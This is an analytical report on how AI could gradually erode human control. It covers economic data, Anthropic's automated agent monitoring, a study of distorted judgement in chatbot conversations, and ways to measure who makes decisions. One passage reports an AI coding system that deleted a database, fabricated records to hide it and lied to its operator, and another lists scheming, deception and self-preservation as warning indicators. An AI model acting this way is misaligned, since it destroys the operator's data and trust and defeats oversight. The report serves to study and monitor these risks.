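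AI may eventually find faults better than people can, and then people would no longer need debugging skills either. They could have one AI check another and step in only when the two disagreed. They would still have to decide which one to believe, and understand the subject well enough to know whether they were getting what they had asked for. None of these experiments measures how many people would need this understanding.

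### From people to institutions

All these studies tested people one at a time, usually on one task. Most trials lasted between a few minutes and a few months, and the older ones used AI that could do much less than current systems. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write whole programs to reduce learning further, because people don't have to think about what to ask. None of the studies took AI away from a whole organisation to see whether its staff could do the work again.

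Rules can make people keep up a skill. Aviation authorities don't let a pilot who hasn't flown for six months fly under instrument rules, which require more mental work than flying by sight. But the pilots in the 747 simulator had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so a limit on inactivity would not have applied to them. Such a limit only helps if pilots practice the skill when they fly, and they got much less practice once the flight computer did the navigating.

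The trials with students and programmers suggest a different danger for organisations. If AI mainly prevents people from learning, an office could keep its expertise until its older staff left, even if no new recruit learned the job. Suppose the tax office stopped teaching recruits to write rulings today, and its youngest trained official was 35. For another 30 years it would have someone who could do the work, and tests of its experienced staff might show no decline until the last of them retired.

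## What AI deployment up to late 2026 shows

Prosperity from AI can hide a loss of human control only if people are better off. By late 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI had become far more capable, but the average American worker's pay had barely changed after inflation. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own work it hands to AI, which provide early evidence of who makes the decisions once AI does most of a job.

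### Productivity, pay and profits

If AI is making a country richer, productivity, or output per hour of work, should eventually grow faster. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly rates vary too much for one high figure to establish a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports a rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the whole year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), the same as the average since 1947.

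Productivity has grown faster since the end of 2019 than it did between 2007 and 2019, when it rose by only 1.5% a year. AI may have contributed, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks most of the improvement came before the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, tighter cost control and investment (interview in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). The effect of AI could also be real but too small to detect. If a quarter of the economy used AI and became 2% more productive in a year, that would add half a percentage point to national productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons.

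Workers have gained little so far. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits rose by 3.7%, but fell by 0.1% after inflation. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, fell to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

The share is lower by a broader measure. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees received less than half. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out farms and government and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn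 from their own work.

Pay can rise while the labour share falls. If a worker produces $100 an hour and earns $55, and a new machine raises those figures to $110 and $57, she is better off even though her share has dropped from 55% to 52%. Prosperity could hide this kind of relative disempowerment. But in the year to mid-2026, American workers' share fell and their pay did not rise.

AI can't have caused most of the decline in US workers' share of national income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a share that was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least two-thirds of the fall happened long before chatbots. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates the start of the decline to 2001.

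Spending on AI adds less to the American economy than its size suggests, because much of the hardware is imported. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. When an American company buys an imported server, statisticians add its price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the server adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP) until someone uses it to produce something valuable.

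AI may still bring broad gains. Daco says that in the 1990s a handful of technology companies profited first, and wages rose once cheap software had spread through the economy. He sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable. If the gains reach most people only after companies and governments have handed many decisions to AI, prosperity can't explain why nobody objected in the early years.

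These statistics also exclude the benefits people get for free. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her lease may avoid a lawyer's fee, which would lower GDP by that amount. People could therefore feel that AI is improving their lives even though their pay hasn't risen.

### Who does the work at Anthropic

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes most of the company's code. Reports put the share at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Across AI research and development more broadly, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

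An ordinary task shows how these numbers can differ so much. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to speed up a slow program. The system writes 200 lines of code, but she notices that it has misidentified the slow part. She explains the problem, the system tries again, and she rewrites ten lines herself before approving the result.

AI did nearly all of this work, measured by lines. But AI probably didn't lead it, because the engineer found the mistake and told the system what to do about it.

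Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research (such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Even if an AI system wrote all the code, people who chose the experiments would still be setting the aims, provided they understood the results well enough to choose.

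AI is also getting better at choosing the next step in research. The Next Web describes an internal test of Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Once researchers know that the AI's choice is usually at least as good as their own, they have a sensible reason to stop overruling it.

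Research has not sped up as much as the share of AI-written code might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The fact that coding is only part of research could explain much of this. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

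Estimates of a speed-up are hard to trust. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, cites its own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. Another weakness of Anthropic's 26% figure is that Claude did the rating. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 groups of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

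On this scale, AI leads a task if it can do most of the work from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. People's control over the 26% that Claude led therefore depends on how they supervise.

Much of that supervision is automated. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August. One monitoring system checks actions before the agents take them and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Another reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. It sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers.

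Engineers also see the results of the tasks they assign, so this review is not the only human attention the work gets. Fifty transcripts could be plenty if the system reliably puts the worst ones at the top. But the reviewers can't tell whether it does by reading only what it sends them. They are in a similar position to the officials in the imaginary tax office, who could see waiting times but not the reasons for a ruling.

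None of these figures shows what would happen if Anthropic had to work without AI for a month. Companies have paused or withdrawn AI systems, as a later section describes, but stopping one model for a few days is much easier than going back to writing all the code by hand. If AI writes code faster than engineers can read it and they stop reading most of it, their company will end up with code that no employee understands.

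### Deference in private conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, looks for a loss of control in individual lives. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values.

The paper illustrates this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or distort her judgement by pressuring her to put the economy first when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might be busy, ask it to write her public comment, and submit a comment that doesn't reflect her view. She could have written a better one herself, so people can lose control of a decision without losing any ability.

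The researchers couldn't observe people's true values in chat transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for such distortions. They used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but one level can separate moderate from severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were even rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

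A rate per conversation can make the problem look smaller than it is for each person. Someone who had 300 conversations a year, each with a one in 1,300 chance of severe distortion, would have about a one in five chance of experiencing it at least once that year. The risk was greater among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it, some of whom asked it whether to shower or eat first. The real figure is therefore probably much lower for most people and much higher for a few.

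The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. In 0.018%, they had taken actions that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and later telling the AI "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following an AI's advice never return to the conversation to say so.

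Users who sent messages they hadn't really meant often regretted it immediately, frequently because the message had damaged a relationship. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. It is easier for people to notice that they have lost control of an action than of a belief, because they can see an action's consequences but have to doubt a belief before they can check it.

The researchers studied change over time using conversations that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, particularly after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't know what caused it. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and told it about more personal matters.

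Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion. This is the most direct evidence so far that people can be pleased with an AI while it puts their judgement at risk. An AI company that judged its product by user ratings would see those ratings improve as the problem got worse, much as Christiano predicted for goals that are easy to measure.

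Ratings can also affect how the next AI behaves, because companies train AI on human feedback. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with the greater potential for distortion, so training an AI to score well on it wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

The study doesn't compare AI with human advisers, so it isn't clear whether AI makes people defer more or only makes their deference visible to researchers. Friends also tell people that their boyfriends are narcissists, and are often thanked for it. And people who let a chatbot write a break-up message may not want one to run their tax office.

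### Governments that gave AI a formal role

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant that had been helping people use the government's website. He put it in charge of public procurement, promised tenders free of corruption, and said ministries would hand over decisions on tenders step by step. Reuters reported in *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) that the government gave no details of how people would oversee Diella. The president's decree made Rama legally responsible for creating and running Diella, and did not appoint the software to office.

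Even a perfectly fair AI system would leave officials a lot of power over tenders. If an official writes the requirements for a new bridge so that only his cousin's company can meet them, the system will correctly choose that company. The people who build and run the system could also influence it. In December 2025, an Albanian court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The main risk in Albania may therefore be that control passes to less visible officials rather than to AI.

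Rama also didn't appeal to prosperity when he appointed Diella. He argued that human officials were corrupt, which is similar to the Heartland Institute's explanation for why young Americans might want AI to make policy.

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write its laws (*UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first*, Financial Times, 2025). A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would link the country's laws to court rulings and data on public services, so that an AI system could track each law's effects and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. That June, it announced that an AI system would also join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

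Ministers and the rulers of the seven emirates kept the power to approve laws. The public had little control to lose, because the country's partly elected council can recommend changes to a bill but can't block it. But the rulers could lose some of their control. A cabinet that used to discuss ten draft laws a month and now receives 17 has less time for each, unless it meets for longer. If ministers also stop asking why the system suggested a change, its advice will in practice become law.

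The United States uses AI in a less visible role that affects individuals more directly. In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a planned six-year trial in six states. Private companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments are medically necessary before Medicare pays for them. Only a licensed clinician may reject a request, so a person still makes the final decision.

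But Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save by preventing unnecessary treatment. A company that wanted to increase its income could give each clinician 200 cases a day, leaving little more than two minutes for each. The clinician would still sign every rejection, as officials did in the tax office. The rule guarantees that a clinician is involved, but not that she has the time, information or incentive to disagree.

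In all three countries, people kept the legal right to decide. Whether they also kept control depends on how often they question the AI's advice and whether they could do the work without it. None of the announcements committed a government to publishing information on either.

### How the five links stand

As of late 2026, AI has enriched some shareholders in the United States and made many tasks easier, but average pay doesn't yet show an early, widespread gain. Signs that people willingly give up control to AI come mainly from private life, where they approve of conversations in which they defer to it. Governments have given AI formal roles for other reasons, including speed, cost and distrust of officials. If those reasons are strong enough, governments could cede many decisions to AI even if the public never becomes prosperous or grateful.

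The third link is largely unmeasured, though it is the most urgent to test at the AI companies. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it. Most of the engineers there learned to program before AI could do it for them, so they could probably still take the work back, though slowly. The people who replace them will be less able to do so.

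The evidence on the fourth link is mixed. User ratings rose with the risk to people's judgement, which is consistent with masking. The national figures are not, because real pay was flat and the labour share's record low made headlines. The labour share is also a rough indicator of how much the economy depends on workers, and therefore of their implicit influence. Americans can follow its decline in quarterly figures, but knowing about it has not reversed it in 25 years.

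Nobody can judge the fifth link from these cases, because none of them includes an attempt to take back a decision that people had lost the ability to make. Even the oldest government scheme here was little more than a year old in late 2026, while the tax office took ten years to lose the ability to clear a week's disputes by itself.

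## Measuring who makes the decisions

Prosperity can hide a loss of control only while people don't measure control itself. The fourth link, that the measures people watch keep improving, would no longer hold if governments and companies also tracked who actually makes their decisions. Researchers have proposed many measures of this, but some of the obvious ones would be hard to collect, and several could mislead.

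### Why income, growth and satisfaction are not enough

A measure can reveal a loss of control only if the loss changes it. Suppose two towns have the same average income, growing by 3% a year. In the first, the council often rejects plans from its AI system, and it employs planners who can write better ones. In the second, the planners left years ago and the council approves whatever the system proposes. Nobody could tell from the income figures which town had lost control, at least until the second council wanted something that the system didn't offer.

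Growth figures also include output regardless of whom it serves. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which almost all activity eventually goes into AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure running calculations that no human understands or needs. GDP could grow quickly throughout this shift.

Satisfaction ratings may not show whether people are losing control. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk, as the previous section described. According to Anthropic's summary of that research, ratings fell below average once people seemed to have acted on the AI's moral judgements or sent the messages it wrote. A company might therefore get more accurate ratings by asking for them a month later.

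Waiting doesn't always help, though, because users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Users also chose whether to give ratings, so the ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences.

### Measures of the economy

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would keep the labour share and add AI's share of GDP, counted separately from both labour and capital. National accounts normally treat income from an AI system as its owner's, like rent from a warehouse. A separate figure would show how much of the economy's income comes from work that AI does.

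The United States can't get this figure from its national accounts. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, explain why in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*. The bureau's tables distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking but have no separate category for AI. The bureau counts AI chips with other chips, and AI software with other software. A government survey asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported spending money on it, but later surveys haven't asked consistently. New data collection would take many years to set up.

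International statistical standards are only starting to account for AI. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the rulebook for calculating GDP, classes AI as a distinct type of software. But Coyle and Poquiz (2025) think the early stages of an AI transformation would be hard to see in current statistics, and the OECD notes that AI investment still has no standard definition.

Even perfect accounts of this kind would miss much of what matters for control, because they would measure the production of AI rather than what AI does. If the imaginary tax office paid £1 million a year for its system, the accounts would record £1 million however many rulings the system wrote. Falling prices would make the figure even more misleading. If the price of an AI task dropped by 90% and people used AI for five times as many tasks, spending on AI would halve.

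Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. This measures control more directly, since every purchase is a decision, but no official statistic covers it yet. The practice is new. In September 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people were using AI to shop but not yet to pay (PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026)). A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that AI agents were increasingly buying digital services with cryptocurrency.

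Counting agents' payments could understate or overstate how much AI decides. If a shopper asks an AI which washing machine to buy, follows its advice and pays with her own card, the payment looks like a human decision. An agent that makes 10,000 tiny payments for data looks far more independent than it is if its owner chose the budget and the purpose.

Another proposal is to measure the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Companies could estimate this from their own records, much as Anthropic did for its research work, but they would have to decide what counts as major. A supermarket's directors might approve all ten of the year's big investments while an AI system set millions of prices. If the company counted only the investments as major, it would report that AI made none of its major decisions, even though the prices affected customers more than most of the investments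 did.

The last economic measure compares wealth in industries that rely heavily on AI with wealth in those that rely on people. Share prices and company accounts provide some of the data. The industries are hard to sort because a law firm may still appear to rely on people long after AI has started writing most of its contracts. Wealth also isn't the same as control, as Millidge argued about shareholders.

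*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general objection to measures of AI use. If everyone uses AI to write code, they may have lost control of their software or be building things they couldn't build before. The post suggests supplementing usage figures with interviews and asking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can use AI to produce the picture she has in mind has more control than one who generates fifty pictures and picks the best.

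### Measures of culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed cultural content comes mainly from AI rather than people. This would show who supplies the stories and arguments that shape public opinion. Researchers can sample popular videos and articles, but software for detecting AI text makes mistakes, and authorship doesn't reliably show who decided what went into the content. A director might control every scene of an AI-generated film, while someone who makes their own videos might choose every topic according to what a recommendation algorithm promotes.

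They would also track how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations also found signs of severe emotional attachment in about one in 1,200 conversations and of severe dependence in about one in 2,500. In about one in 3,900, the user treated Claude as an absolute authority, in some cases calling it "Master". These figures cover one general-purpose assistant, so the rates may be much higher for apps designed as companions. Attachment is also not in itself a loss of control.

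Developers could also test a new model's power to persuade, including whether it can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent an ideology, and then monitor its influence on users after release. But a test would measure how a model affects a volunteer in an hour, and an assistant that people consult every day for years might influence them more, even with much weaker arguments. Kulveit and colleagues also propose studying how ideas and customs pass between people as AI becomes more common, which is harder to quantify.

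The first proposed political measure is the complexity of laws, because citizens can't easily challenge rules they don't understand. The data are public, and Katz and Bommarito, in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (2014), scored the US Code by its structure, language and the links between its provisions. But laws were becoming complicated long before AI, and a simple law can hide a complicated system. A one-sentence act requiring the tax office to charge whatever its AI system rates as fair would score as very simple, although nobody could work out their tax bill from it.

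Governments could also report where they use AI in courts, policymaking and the security services. US federal agencies already publish lists of their AI uses, but the lists leave out intelligence agencies, where secrecy makes control hardest to check. A list also counts a spam filter the same as a system that decides who gets a disability pension.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues want to know how well democratic methods still influence outcomes. Political scientists have tried to measure this by comparing what people want with what governments do. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), studied 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of rich Americans and interest groups. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are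 right, average citizens already had so little influence that a further loss would be hard to detect. The match between policy and public opinion could also improve for a bad reason, since it would be perfect if AI persuaded citizens to want whatever the government was going to do.

### Counting who can settle a decision

Most of these measures describe how widely society uses AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, instead starts from the decision itself. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision.

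The central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition. A minimal coalition is one that would stop being decisive if it lost any member, so here it has exactly three members.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. In what they call human disenfranchisement, AI replaces people, so fewer of them take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI gains decision-making power of its own. AI can also control the agenda by shaping which options people get to consider.

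Coalition size matters mainly for the first of these. If a committee shrinks from five people to three because AI now does the preparatory work, a decision needs the agreement of only two people instead of three, even though every coalition is still entirely human.

### A panel with five seats

A panel that rules on difficult tax cases can illustrate AI enfranchisement. It has five seats and decides by majority. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so it has ten minimal coalitions. At first all ten are human. The office then gives the seats to AI systems one by one:

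| AI seats | Only humans | Humans and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, nine of the ten smallest winning groups include an AI. The three humans can still overrule the AI systems, but only if they all agree. With three AI seats, one winning group contains no humans, and the two remaining humans can't win without support from an AI.

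At this step, the ability to decide every case alone passes from the humans to the AI systems, although the share of groups that include an AI rises only from 90% to 100%. Anyone using the measure should therefore watch for the last all-human group to disappear and the first all-AI group to appear, as well as for the overall trend.

Counting groups also understates AI's influence if the AI systems vote alike. Suppose the two AI seats are held by copies of the same model that always agree, and each of the three humans is equally likely to vote either way. The AI systems then lose only when all three humans vote against them, which happens one time in eight. They get their way in 87.5% of cases, compared with 62.5% for each human.

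Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition can settle every choice. The panel with three AI seats hasn't reached that state, because nine other groups can still win. It would do so if a new rule made the agreement of those three AI systems both necessary and sufficient for every ruling. The humans could then keep their seats and keep voting, but their votes could never change a ruling.

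A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign, though. A panel of five humans that requires unanimity also has only one, made up of all five members. The end state is alarming only because of who the coalition includes and excludes.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never escape the end state he fears. The AI systems would be in control, so they would have to choose to give power back. People might have lost the skills to take over. And AI would be so deeply embedded in institutions that removing it would be complicated and expensive.

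For the tax panel, the first reason holds only if nobody outside the panel can change it. Parliament could abolish all five seats if it still had the votes and the staff to replace the panel. So which groups can change the rules matters more than which can win a case. The number of panels with AI majorities does not by itself show whether a country is still in control, since the country could keep the power to change procedures with a hundred such panels or lose it with none.

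### When AI only drafts the options

AI can also shape a decision without having a vote. Suppose the panel again has five human members, who must set a monthly allowance for people who care for a sick relative. The members prefer £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500, and each votes for the option closest to the amount they prefer.

If a five-member panel could consider any amount, it would settle on £300, because at least three members prefer it to any lower amount and at least three prefer it to any higher one. But an AI system drafts the options and lists only £100 and £200. The panel chooses £200 by four votes to one. If the system had listed only £400 and £500, the same people would have chosen £400, also by four to one.

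In both cases, humans cast every vote and make up all ten of the panel's minimal coalitions. The result even looks more decisive than the 3–2 vote that £300 would have won against £200. The AI system might leave out £300 without being aimed at a particular outcome, either because it learned from old rulings that were nearly all for smaller amounts or because £300 would complicate another benefit.

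The measures can reveal this kind of control only if they count drafting as part of the decision. If the panel can vote only on what the AI lists, it can choose £300 only when the AI lists it and three humans vote for it. Each minimal coalition for £300 then has four members, always including the AI. The coalitions have grown, so anyone who looked only at their size might think power had become more widely shared.

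Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three pathways, because people may not know that the missing options existed. Human officials have always been able to leave options out of their advice to ministers. But officials in different offices tend to leave out different options, whereas one AI model could leave out the same option in every town hall in the country.

Any panel member who thought of £300 and had the right to add it could undo the effect. An organisation could test whether this still happens by asking people to write their own options for a sample of decisions before they see the AI's list, then counting how often the panel preferred an option the AI had left out. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

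### From the model to an audit

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should test how AI systems affect human decision-making, just as they already test what the systems can do. Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high, such as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Organisations should track who belongs to their decisive coalitions over many years, because each change may look minor on its own. They should also check whether they could restore human decision-making, which the next section covers.

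By June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions. An auditor would face a difficulty that the panel doesn't have, because few organisations write down everyone whose agreement counts. If a minister has the final say on a contract but always signs what the AI recommends, the written rules make her a decisive coalition of one, even though the AI decides in practice.

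Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. An override rate is easy to calculate from an organisation's records but hard to interpret. If officials reject 2% of an AI's recommendations, the other 98% may have been right, or the officials may not have read them.

### Watching the AI or the institution

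Another approach is to look for warning signs in the AI systems themselves. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. The framework, published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, separates indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are evidence that those behaviours have happened.

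All seven of their indicators concern what AI systems do:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or getting around human control with the help of other AI systems.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
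- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data or human help without permission.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but isn't what the developers intended.
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less reliable or less safe during use.

The framework has a baseline with no such behaviour and five warning levels above it. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research. At Level 5, people's means of control have fundamentally failed and harm is widespread. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

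One of their examples suggests that people could disagree about which level a case belongs to. The AI coding system that wiped a company's database, mentioned in the first section, also created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover this up and falsely told its operator that the data couldn't be recovered. As an isolated incident, this case would belong to Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link it to three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and Level 4 includes cases with three or more indicators, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

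The tax office would probably stay at the baseline for all ten years, because its system never schemes, lies or resists being switched off, even as the office loses the ability to do without it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise this danger. They distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system escapes its restrictions, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually give up decisions or can no longer resist what they don't understand. They compare the second kind to how Soviet citizens at first supported the Bolsheviks' promises and gradually ceded their property and freedom of speech to the party. But their indicators are much better suited to the first kind.

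*Goal misgeneralisation* gives the example of an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid quickly by neglecting the people who are hardest to reach. An aid agency that published only its average delivery time would see the figure improve, and might find the problem only by checking who had received nothing.

Measures of institutions have the opposite weakness. A board with five human members would pass any count of coalitions, even if an AI system was lying to all five. If the same system compiled the figures on how often people overruled it, those figures could not be trusted. Organisations therefore need both kinds of monitoring, and they need people or independent software to collect the data.

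### Indicators that organisations could start using

The most useful indicators test whether people's involvement makes a difference. One way is to give reviewers cases they ought to reject, as the LessWrong post suggests. Airports already test security staff this way by sometimes adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose officials in each of two tax offices override 2% of the AI's rulings. An inspector secretly adds 50 wrong rulings to each office's work and makes sure that none reaches a taxpayer. Officials in one office catch 45 and those in the other catch five, a difference that the override rates alone would not show.

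| Indicator | Source of data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Wrong recommendations mixed into ordinary cases | Reviewers may catch only familiar kinds of error |
| Override rate and minutes spent per case | Records of the organisation's decisions | A low rate may mean good advice or careless review |
| Smallest groups that can settle a decision or change the rules | Laws, contracts and computer permissions | People who approve everything still count |
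| How often people prefer an option the AI left out | Decisions for which people first draft their own options | People who use AI every day may overlook the same options |
| Regret some months later | Follow-up surveys of users | People who still hold false beliefs may regret nothing |

Any of these measures could become less informative once it is a target. Suppose a law requires a human in every group that can approve a tax ruling. The panel with three AI seats breaks this law because the three AI systems can approve a ruling by themselves. The office could comply by hiring one person whose signature every ruling needs. Every group that can approve a ruling would then include a human, but if she signs everything, the rulings will be the same as before.

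The office would have a strong reason to do this. The signer might cost £40,000 a year, while enough experts to examine every case might cost millions. She would also be a convenient person to blame for a bad ruling.

Planted errors would expose a signer who doesn't read the rulings, if an outside inspector chose the errors and the office didn't know which they were. But even a careful signer may have no effect on the rulings. A reply to the LessWrong post points out that organisations sometimes respond slowly to failures their reviewers have correctly identified, or don't respond at all because they fear legal liability. The inspector would therefore also have to check how often the office changed its ruling when the signer reported a genuine error.

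## Detecting a loss in time to reverse it

People can regain control only if they notice its loss while they can still act. David Collingridge explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which refineries and carmakers had designed their fuels and engines around before most people worried about lead in the air.

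The Collingridge dilemma resembles the fifth link, the claim that by the time the loss of control is visible, it is too late to reverse. But Collingridge argued only that late change is hard. The phase-out of CFCs and Germany's replacement of Russian gas both came late and cost less than industry had predicted. Collingridge also doubted that better forecasts would solve the dilemma, and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply.

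Whether a warning comes in time depends on how long the response takes. Suppose that in the imaginary tax office, the last official who can write a ruling will retire in five years. If the office needs a year to confirm the warning, parliament then needs two to agree on a response, and new staff need three to train, the warning has come a year too late.

### Slower recovery as a warning

A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then turn murky within a season and stay murky even if farmers use less fertiliser. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed ways to anticipate such changes. They mainly suggested watching how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. Near a tipping point, the forces that pull the system back to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly, a pattern ecologists call critical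 slowing down.

In the tax office, the equivalent might be the time officials spend checking each of the AI system's drafts. Suppose they normally spend 20 minutes, but one busy month they spend only 10. They soon return to 20 minutes if checking is a healthy habit, but they may take much longer to return if they have started to see it as pointless.

The simplest model of this has one equation, in which x is the gap between the current checking time and the normal one:

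dx/dt = −r·x + random shocks

The recovery rate, r, sets how fast the gap closes. After one month, a fraction e^(−r) of it remains, and this is also the correlation between one month's figure and the next. The variance, which measures how widely the figures scatter around normal, is proportional to 1/r. If the recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a month, the figures change as follows:

| | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.1 |
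|---|---|---|
| Gap one month after a ten-minute drop | 6.1 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| Gap after six months | 0.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Correlation from month to month | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Variance, compared with the first case | 1 | 5 |

The long-run average is 20 minutes in both cases, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no difference.

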